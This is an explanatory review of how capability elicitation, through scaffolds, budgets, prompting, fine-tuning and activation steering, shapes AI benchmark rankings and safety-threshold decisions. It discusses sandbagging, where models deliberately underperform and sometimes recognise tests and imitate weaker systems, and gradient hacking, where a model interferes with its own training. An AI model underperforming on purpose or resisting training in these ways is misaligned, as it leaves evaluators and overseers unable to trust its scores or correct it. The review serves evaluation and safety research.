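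Some scaffolds help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones to use on four sets of questions about what people know, believe or want. The strong models could use 5% of the questions to try out and revise their scaffolds. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Scaffolds helped it more than they helped Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started higher.

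These were question sets rather than agent tasks, but the reason for the gains also applies to agents. The successful scaffolds moved much of the reasoning into ordinary code and enforced the correct answer format. Having the weaker model reason longer or make more attempts helped less. As in ComtradeBench, the choice of model affects the result less when the scaffold handles more of the task.

A scaffold can close the gap between models by doing the difficult parts itself, or widen it by giving the model more to organise. The effect depends on the scaffold's design, so evaluators can't correct for a scaffold by adjusting every model's score in the same way.

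### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness doesn't favour any provider, and the foundation uses it for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the information available to it as it works. Both results came out on the same day, so the 37.2-point difference is an elicitation gap, not progress over time.

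Whether this changes a ranking depends on what other models would gain from similar help. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. If that score is comparable with Astra's Standard score, Astra led by 32.5 points. If Opus 5 also gained 37.2 points from features designed for it, it would reach 67.4%, which is above Astra's Standard score but far below Astra's score with its own adapter.

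Comparing Opus 5 at its best with Astra in the Standard harness could reverse the order, even though Astra would win both fair comparisons. The opposite mismatch, Astra's 99.9% against Opus 5's 30.2%, would more than double Astra's lead. These gains for Opus 5 are hypothetical, and we can't infer their actual size from Astra's two scores.

OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. That is fair for the Provider Adapter result, but the Standard harness still leaves room to compare models.

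### Identical conditions or the best set-up for each model

The main argument for identical conditions is that they make a difference in scores easier to explain. If two models have the same scaffold, tools and budget, a developer can't win simply by spending more time on engineering. Other researchers can also repeat the test without access to the developer's private software.

Testing models under identical conditions can still favour one of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which a scaffold tuned for one model produced a lower score with another, much as settings tuned for AdamW can make a different optimiser perform worse. A shared scaffold can also become outdated, and rankings based on it may then poorly reflect how people use the models.

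Giving each model its best set-up avoids these problems and is closer to what many customers do. A company that can use OpenAI's context features has good reason to care about the Provider Adapter score. A low score in an unsuitable scaffold could lead the company to reject a model that would have worked well for it.

It is hard to make "best" mean the same thing for each model. A developer knows its own model better than an outside tester and can make more attempts to improve the scaffold. Choosing the highest of several results also favours systems that scored well by chance, especially if the evaluator tries more scaffolds for one model than another. Qian and colleagues' experiment showed that a scaffold can contain so much of the solution that the score partly measures the skill of whoever built it.

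How to compare models should depend on the decision the comparison will inform. A company already committed to one scaffold should test every model in it, because results from other scaffolds don't matter to that company. If it can still choose its scaffold, it should tune every model equally, using tasks that aren't in the final test, and then compare the best resulting systems.

Someone making a general claim about models needs results from several scaffolds. In the GAIA table, GPT-5.5 has the highest average and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest single score. The average is more useful to someone who doesn't know which scaffold they will use, and the highest score to someone who can choose.

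Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept either a common scaffold or a planned comparison of several, as long as evaluators publish the details. The smallest useful comparison has two models and two scaffolds. It requires twice as many runs as testing both models in one scaffold, but it can show whether the winner changes with the scaffold.

### Token and cost budgets

Even in the same scaffold, two models may use very different amounts of computation. Evaluators can limit tokens, cost, time or steps, and each limit affects models differently. For example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task, which favors models that do more in each step.

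The price per token can be a poor guide to the total cost. On the easier GAIA questions, using the ReAct scaffold, Starace found that Claude Sonnet cost about $0.44 per correct answer and Claude Opus about $0.24, although Opus costs more per token. Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right. These figures come from usage logs and published prices, so actual bills may have differed.

On the harder questions, ReAct produced about 4,800 output tokens per attempt, compared with 2,900 for the planner-then-executor scaffold, and made more than three times as many tool calls. Four of the five models still scored higher with the planner-then-executor scaffold. The difference in tools may explain part of this, but the result shows that the amount of computation alone doesn't fully describe a budget.

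A larger budget can change models' ranking as well as their scores if some models gain more than others. Suppose that model A gains 3 points and model B gains 5 each time the token budget doubles.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50 | 44 |
| 2× | 53 | 49 |
| 4× | 56 | 54 |
| 8× | 59 | 59 |
| 16× | 62 | 64 |

If agent B starts 6 points behind agent A and gains 2 more points than A with each doubling of the budget, it catches up after three doublings. A test at four times the original budget would raise both scores but still put A first. In METR's comparison of human experts and AI agents, the order did reverse as the budget grew. Allowing more attempts at each problem can also change the order, for example between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version.

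Some limits affect only certain models. In Starace's experiment, Claude Haiku and Sonnet could take in at most 200,000 tokens at once. The accumulated text became too long in 33 attempts, and 27 of those were by Haiku in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. A larger total budget wouldn't have solved this without a way to shorten the text.

Reasoning settings are another part of the budget. Starace turned extended reasoning off for all five models, so the GAIA ranking might change with it on. Hardy and colleagues treated high and minimal reasoning settings of the same model as different models. Their figures therefore measure how stable rankings are when the scaffold changes, but not whether two models would keep their order if both used more reasoning.

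Evaluators who can't run every model at the largest budget can run all of them at two smaller ones. If the leading model gains more from the increase, there is no sign that a larger budget would reverse the order. If the model behind gains more, they should test it next at a larger budget, because its gains may shrink before it catches up. METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds partly because better elicitation might raise them.

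## Testing elicitation on models with a known hidden skill

If a model scores poorly after a serious attempt at elicitation, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the skill or the attempt wasn't good enough. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation itself by hiding skills in language models and measuring how much of each skill they could recover.

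A password-locked model performs well when its prompt contains a certain password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers use the password to measure the attainable score, then try to reach that score without it.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model possesses a skill if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the skill. The score with the password is therefore the attainable score for prompting, though tools or long training might raise it further.

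### The share of the gap recovered

The share of the gap recovered compares the improvement from elicitation with the improvement from the password. If a model scores 20% when locked, 65% after elicitation and 80% with the password, the share is

$$\frac{\text{elicited}-\text{locked}}{\text{known}-\text{locked}} = \frac{65-20}{80-20} = 75\%.$$

The share can exceed 100% if the elicitation teaches the model something new, or by chance.

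A method that recovers different shares from different models can rank them wrongly. These invented scores show how:

| Model | Locked | Elicited | With password | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 65 | 80 | 75% |
| Y | 20 | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| Z | 50 | 69.5 | 76 | 75% |

The models rank X, Z, Y with the password but Y, Z, X after elicitation. Y beats X because the evaluator recovered all of Y's gap and only three quarters of X's. Z also beats X, although the evaluator recovered three quarters of both gaps, because the missing quarter is 15 points for X and only 6.5 for Z. Recovering equal shares therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because the order depends on how many points the evaluator fails to recover from each model.

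### How many demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues used five tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, explaining what is wrong with a program, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. For the first four, they locked models with about 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations (examples of good answers).

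On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Its answers are single choices, which carry less information than full solutions and are easier to memorise.

Fine-tuning fell short in two cases. One was the faulty programs, where the model stayed well below its score with the password, however many reference explanations the researchers used. When given the password, the model imitated a strong model. Fine-tuning on that strong model's explanations brought it close to its score with the password, so the reference explanations were probably too hard for it to copy.

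In the other case, the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their known scores, and extra demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score in such a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

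Evaluators who have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faults, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the problems. The locked model therefore produced few correct answers to reward.

Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models as a stand-in for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. They found, however, that fine-tuning a model on tasks where it was already doing its best did not restore its performance on the tasks where it was holding back. In Greenblatt and colleagues' successful transfers, the model was locked on the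 training tasks too, which may explain the difference.

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic found that training on one correct demonstration of the right task fully restored the performance of every underperforming model, while prompting was unreliable. Training was less useful for identifying which models were underperforming. In the final exercise, a team trained five models without knowing which were underperforming and still classified only two correctly, partly because training sometimes raised the scores of normal models too. An evaluator who trains only the models they suspect will therefore compare them unfairly with the rest.

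### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs. The paper tested ordinary password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which are harder to unlock, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and on programming problems.

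On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On the programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods tended to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

A later test of some of the same models gave a less favourable result for fine-tuning. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested two password-locked and two circuit-broken versions of Mistral. The table shows the percentages of correct answers. "Chat" models are trained to follow instructions.

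| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
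| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last method is the researchers' own. It works on attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. It finds the heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with related heads when the model underperforms, then trains a small adjustment to those heads.

On the ordinary locked models, both kinds of prompting beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. A likely reason is that fine-tuning had too few demonstrations. It used only four in the study's main comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied greatly between runs. For example, the average of 28.2% has a standard deviation of 17 points.

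The same study shows that a ranking can depend strongly on the elicitation method. Niyigaba and colleagues told four other models to underperform on MMLU and then tried to recover their scores.

| Model | Five examples | Fine-tuning a small added set | Best of up to eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0 | 57.1 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-24B | 15.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
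| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.3 | 60.1 | 63.7 |

Only one of the six pairs, Llama and Mistral, has the same order in the first two columns. Qwen is first with examples in the prompt and last after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned scores of the bottom three are too variable to rank with confidence, but Llama's change from 53 points behind Qwen to 17 points ahead is probably real. Llama's and Qwen's best results are almost equal. An evaluator who tried only one method would have seen a large difference between them, and which model led would have depended on the method.

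### Why steering failed, and a version that works

Steering usually means adding a fixed amount to a model's internal signals. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the signal to the value it has when the model is doing its best. The procedure is:

1. Record the model's internal signals on a few questions, both when it is doing its best and when it is underperforming.
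2. At each layer, subtract one average from the other to find the direction $v$ in which they differ.
3. Measure the average position along $v$ when the model is doing its best. Call this $t^*$.
4. When the model answers new questions, move its signal $h$ to that position and leave everything else unchanged:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^*v.$$

The researchers made this change at five layers, which they chose by testing which ones brought the model's answers closest to its best.

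In one small Qwen model, the signal was at −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the signal had moved about 61% of the way, to around 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the signal to zero, another common technique, moves it only 29% of the way, so it recovered little of this model's accuracy.

On school science questions, reference-grafting recovered an average of 94% to 101% of the gap in each of eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Setting the signal to zero recovered 6% to 101%, depending on the model.

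That variation is enough to make two similar models look very different. Qwen2.5-32B gained 98 points from the password and Gemma-2-27B gained 96, so both must score at least 96% with it. Setting the signal to zero recovered 6% of Qwen's gap and all of Gemma's. An evaluator who relied on this technique would have scored Qwen below 10% and Gemma above 95%.

Reference-grafting also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two of Hofstätter and colleagues' own password-locked models, but only 44% in a third. It recovered 92% to 105% in three models specialised in programming, but only 39% in a general model asked to write programs.

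The main weakness is the first step, in which Le and colleagues recorded the password-locked models at their best by giving them the password. A real evaluator wouldn't have it. In a test on hazardous knowledge, a version that never used the password recovered only about 28% of the gap. Recordings from harmless science questions recovered about 90%, but they still required the password. The 94% to 101% figure is therefore what an evaluator could recover after seeing the model do its best a few times. Instead of such recordings, fine-tuning needs correct answers, which may be easier to get.

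Reference-grafting also failed on circuit-broken models. On one such model from Hofstätter and colleagues, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

### When a low score is an upper bound

Even if a method recovers hidden skills from test models, a low score doesn't prove that a model can do no better. Redwood Research's analysis of when elicitation bounds risk separates two versions of this problem. One concerns what people could get a model to do, so the testers need to be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more skill and labour than any likely group of lone terrorists.

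A model might also do something in use that it did not do in the test. An evaluator who relies on prompting has to assume that the model is cooperating. Redwood suggests looking for evidence that the model can't plan to underperform, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that it does worse on hard questions than on easy ones. Redwood doubted that the models of the time could underperform selectively. But in December 2025, Taylor and colleagues cited research in which leading models recognised tests and imitated weaker systems, so evaluators need to check the assumption of cooperation for each new model.

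An evaluator who uses fine-tuning can rely less on the model's cooperation but needs the right training data. A model that would hold back on the test tasks must also hold back on some of the training tasks, or the training will have nothing to correct. For example, if an evaluator trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, the training may not affect a model that holds back only on one of the other five.

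The training must also reward the model's best work over its deliberately poor work. Training on human demonstrations may not do this if the model has a better method of its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts could make it worse. Greenblatt and colleagues' demonstrations had a similar problem because they came from Llama 7B, a less capable model than the one being tested.

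Finally, the training has to be able to change the behaviour. Redwood thinks this will often work, because not holding back is a simple rule to learn, and a few examples are enough to stop models refusing requests. But it gives four reasons why fine-tuning could fail:

- The evaluator may be able to afford too few examples.
- If the model holds back only rarely, correcting this barely reduces its average error, so the training may leave it in place.
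- Some skills may not come directly from training. A future model might learn over a month of use, for instance, even if no one could train it to show that ability on demand.
- A very advanced model might interfere with its own training so that it goes on holding back. Researchers call this gradient hacking, and Redwood is unsure whether it would work.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to elicit a skill, because a model can avoid trying the approaches that would earn a reward. Evaluators can counter this by suggesting approaches and checking that the model really tries them.

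### Are artificial locks a fair test?

Skills researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than skills that no one has yet drawn out. A password-locked model may follow one simple rule about the password, while a model's natural failure to show a skill can depend on context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their models to do the tasks well with the password, so good answers may have been unusually easy to bring out.

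Greenblatt and colleagues' toy task gives some evidence of this. Small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning, though still only a small number. On two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's poor answers raised scores slightly, which suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile. They consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary elicitation failures.

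Artificial locks can also be harder to overcome than ordinary failures. Sadjoli and colleagues raised one model's score by 48 points by rewriting its instructions. This worked because the model had misunderstood what to return. Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU model, by contrast, had learned to answer badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered question. So prompting could fail on a locked model but still work well on an ordinary one.

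For these reasons, evaluators can't use results from locked models to correct other models' scores. A method that recovers 90% of the gap in locked models may not recover 90% in a model whose attainable score is unknown. But tests on locked models can show that a method is uneven. If it recovers nearly everything from one locked model and almost nothing from another, as setting the signal to zero did, evaluators have good reason not to rank other models with it.

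## Safety thresholds and the allowance for under-elicitation

AI developers and government testers use some evaluations to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. They compare the model's score with a threshold, the level of ability at which they think it could contribute to serious harm. An elicitation gap that is equal across models doesn't change their ranking, but if it is large, it can make a dangerous model look safe by keeping its score below the threshold.

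A model that scores below a safety threshold in testing may still turn out to exceed it, for two reasons. Testers may miss an ability that an attacker could already bring out. Or they may test the model well by current standards, and someone may later find a scaffold or fine-tuning method that lifts it over the threshold. More elicitation work before release reduces the first risk but can't rule out the second, so some testers also add a safety margin to the score.

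### A threshold, a score and a margin

Suppose the threshold is 60% on a test of dangerous tasks, and testers add 15 points to every measured score. They clear a model if the total is below 60%. The attainable score here is what a capable attacker could eventually reach.

| Model | Measured score | With margin | Attainable score | Decision | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 42 | 57 | 52 | Clear | Yes |
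| Q | 42 | 57 | 67 | Clear | No |
| R | 50 | 65 | 55 | Restrict | No |
| S | 50 | 65 | 70 | Restrict | Yes |

P and Q have the same measured score, but P's gap is 10 points and Q's is 25. R's gap is only 5 points, so the margin holds R back even though it would have stayed below the threshold. The test also ranks R above Q, although Q is more dangerous.

Let $s$ be the measured score, $g$ the gap, $m$ the margin and $T$ the threshold. The testers wrongly clear a model when

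$$s + m < T \le s + g,$$

which can happen only if $g$ is larger than $m$. A margin as large as the largest possible gap would therefore prevent every wrong clearance. But it would also restrict more models unnecessarily. A margin of 25 points would catch Q, but it would hold back P as well.

Random error needs a separate allowance. If P's 42% came from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, and a one-sided 95% upper limit is about 50%. Adding the 15-point allowance for under-elicitation gives 65%, so a tester who allowed for both would not clear P.

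### How testers try to close the gap

The UK AI Security Institute says one of the main reasons it works on elicitation is to make claims about risk thresholds accurate. Its researchers found that methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer from one model or task to another, so they spent two months agreeing on a checklist for all their teams. The checklist tells researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should then fix obvious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

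AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. Some can build a multi-agent scaffold and pay to run it, while others can only write prompts. Some know enough about a subject to spot a wrong answer. A model's attainable score can therefore differ between kinds of attacker, so a safety claim should specify which attackers it covers.

AISI and its counterparts in other countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's shared guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), warns that poor elicitation can make a score too high as well as too low. If evaluators adjust prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final score, they may choose settings that happen to suit those questions. *Best Practice* calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

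Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on a 50-question test, and each prompt has a true score of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 63%, 13 points too high. In practice, the bias would usually be smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors would be partly correlated.

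To avoid this, the International Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

1. An exploratory set of about two to five questions, for trying things out by hand.
2. A tuning set with 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which evaluators don't look at until the tuning is finished.

The percentages are a starting point, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. On a small test, the split makes the final score much less precise. If a tester holds back 25 of 100 questions for the final score, the standard error of a 42% score doubles from 5 points to 10. A tester who follows this advice may need a larger allowance for random error, or more questions.

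The guidance also covers faults that are easy to mistake for a lack of ability. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed version of it or limit the length of its input. Evaluators should first check that their results roughly match the developer's published scores. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, and read through failed attempts to look for refusals and misunderstood instructions. The document mainly covers automated question sets and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, where scaffolds and tools raise further problems.

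METR describes its elicitation guidelines as a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost. It spent weeks working on some scaffolds, but still treats its published time horizons, which measure the length of task an agent can complete, as lower bounds. As Starace notes, METR warns in its time-horizon paper that proper elicitation can make a very large difference.

A lower bound on a model's capability can be enough to show that the model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If the model scores above the threshold with a simple scaffold, a better scaffold is unlikely to change the decision. If it scores below, the decision depends on how much a better scaffold could raise its score.

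### Company thresholds and the EU Code

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a margin that Anthropic built into its rules in 2023. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the model reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%, by succeeding one time in ten on half the tasks and never on the rest.

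This approach makes sense if attackers can keep trying. Someone with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. But testers also need many attempts to detect such a low rate. With ten attempts at a task, they would see no successes 35% of the time.

The low pass mark helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model always refuses or lacks a tool it needs, its success rate is zero and it fails the task under any pass mark. Testers have to fix problems like these before the margin is useful.

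In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, defined its thresholds by what a model would let people do. A model had "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. No benchmark measures that directly, so OpenAI had to infer it from a set of test scores. Doubts about whether the tests drew out the model's full ability make that inference more uncertain. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 standard, testers should match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but they still have to estimate what such an actor could do.

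According to the International Network, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. This is hard to claim for a low score if the model was tested without tools that real users would have.

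### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. So before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of the model for maximum ability in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

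OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with other models instead of adding a margin to its scores. One of these was o3, which the company had already judged to be below High capability in both areas. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 overall, though the two were about level on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability.

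The other comparison was with open-weight models that anyone could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed them in biology, but often by a small margin. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

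Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Unequal elicitation usually makes a comparison unfair, but here the error was on the side of caution because it made gpt-oss look like a larger advance over its rivals than it was.

The comparison with o3 is less secure. It supports the claim that gpt-oss was below High only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below High, and that judgement also depended on how well testers had elicited o3's abilities. The study also covers only the methods available at the time, whereas people can keep improving an open-weight model for years.

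Testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have been misleading. It scored zero on a set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it outscored the human experts. The zero reflected the model's safety training, which an attacker could remove, rather than a lack of knowledge. On some other tests, the fine-tuned model remained well below the experts.

### How large might later gains be?

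To decide how large a margin should be, testers need to know how much people typically improve models after the original training. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate this by reviewing published results for tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning data. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

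For example, one team had a version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and trained a second model to pick the best. This version outperformed a larger one that submitted a single answer and had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was at least 26. Most of the methods reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. The fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people could afford them.

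These factors have to be converted into points before they can be compared with a threshold. Suppose that on some test, each tenfold increase in training computation adds 12 points. A fivefold gain is then worth about 8 points and a twentyfold gain about 16. Model P scored 42%, so the first gain alone would take it to 50% and the second alone to 58%, both below the threshold of 60%. If the two gains multiplied, they would be worth 24 points together and take P to 66%, above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined methods give diminishing returns, but they did not have enough data to measure this.

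Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of their figures are minimums, which would make a margin based on them too small, but people who publish a new method tend to test it where it works well, which would make the margin too large. A gain can also look very large on a test where extra training barely helps. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on that task, but brought no improvement on many other language tests.

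The figures are also from 2023, when asking a model to reason step by step could improve its results a lot. Many later models do this without being asked. A tester who added the same allowance to a recent reasoning model's score could count that gain twice.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They used a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%, partly because it used more computation and had instructions written for this kind of problem. Adding a 15-point margin to the first score would have given 48%, still about 14 points below the best public result.

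They then forecast benchmark scores for January 2026, with both simple scaffolds and the best public ones. To do this, they predicted how highly people would rate new models in head-to-head comparisons, and used those ratings to predict the scores.

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 33 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 11 points |

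Pimpale and colleagues think the difference on Cybench was smaller probably because far fewer people had tried to get high scores on it. If so, the 11 points reflect how little work people had done, and the room for improvement could be much larger, so the smaller difference doesn't justify a smaller margin for a cybersecurity test. Any margin based on public results can have this problem. Scores on a popular programming test show what thousands of hours of tuning can achieve, but few people outside the laboratories and institutes work on tests of dangerous abilities, and some of those tests are private.

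### Can one margin fit every model?

A margin that suits one model can be far too large or too small for another, even on the same test. In Starace's GAIA experiment, the choice of scaffold mattered far more for some leading models than for others, and he found no guarantee that the gap shrinks as models improve. Davidson and colleagues report that larger models often benefit more from later improvements, because some methods work only once a model is capable enough to use them.

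Adding a fixed number of points also works poorly near the ends of the scale. The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't apply to a model that already scores 80%, since the total would exceed 100%. One alternative is to multiply the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, by a fixed factor. Claude's odds rose from about 0.49 to 1.65, a factor of 3.3. The same factor would raise a score of 80% to 93% and a score of 5% to 15%. This keeps scores below 100%, but it still assumes that different models gain by the same factor, and Starace's results give little reason to expect that.

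Testers could instead measure how each model responds to more elicitation. In this invented example, they increase their effort fourfold twice.

| Elicitation effort | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 34 | 22 |
| 4× | 38 | 32 |
| 16× | 42 | 42 |

Both models end at 42%, 18 points below the 60% threshold. U gains 4 points from each fourfold increase in effort, so at that rate it would need about 500 times more effort to reach 60%. V gains 10 points from each fourfold increase and would need only about 12 times more. An attacker might well manage 12 times more effort but not 500 times. If testers used a single margin, they would treat the two models alike.

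Such projections are rough, because a new technique or one corrected mistake can raise a score suddenly, as happened when Sadjoli and colleagues rewrote a model's instructions. Tests on password-locked models don't help, because they can't show how large the gap is in an ordinary model.

The right margin also depends on what the developer can do after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest it could be smaller if the developer monitors how people use the model and can block risky improvements. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, so its margin has to cover improvements over a much longer period. METR says its research on improvements after training could inform a safety margin, but the gaps in its GPT-4 experiments varied too much with the starting point to support a single figure.

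### Old models and under-elicited models in published research

People who set policy also rely on academic studies of what AI can do. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, examined how well such studies represent the systems available at the time of each study. A language model searched 112,303 records published between 2022 and early 2026 and picked out 18,574 that tested named AI models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields.

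The researchers compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of this lag is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, the audit assumed testing 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median lag to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.52. Those papers may come from unusually careful researchers, but the lower figure suggests that the headline number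 depends heavily on the 180-day assumption.

Gringras and Salahshoor call the overall mismatch a "publication elicitation gap", but most of the gap they measure in points comes from the choice of model. Testing an old model is a different problem from testing a current one badly. If a 2026 study tests GPT-4o mini with excellent prompts, the score may be accurate for that model but provide little evidence about newer ones, and the study would need a newer model to fix this. If a study tests GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off and no tools, the model is current but the score may be far below what it could reach, and more elicitation would improve the result.

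The audit also distinguishes a third possibility, in which researchers chose a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available. The median difference for these papers was 12.63 points, but every difference had to be positive because the definition counts only stronger alternatives. About two-thirds of the cases compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day puts it outside the audit's time window and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

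The evidence on elicitation comes from what papers disclose. Among papers with readable full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21% reported whether reasoning was on. Of those that tested a model capable of using tools, only 5.6% reported whether it had access to any. Papers reported prompting methods much more often, at 72%. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model.

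Researchers who left out details may still have elicited the models well, but readers can't tell whether a low score came from the model or the set-up. The problem is worse when a paper generalises beyond the models it tested. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models as a whole.

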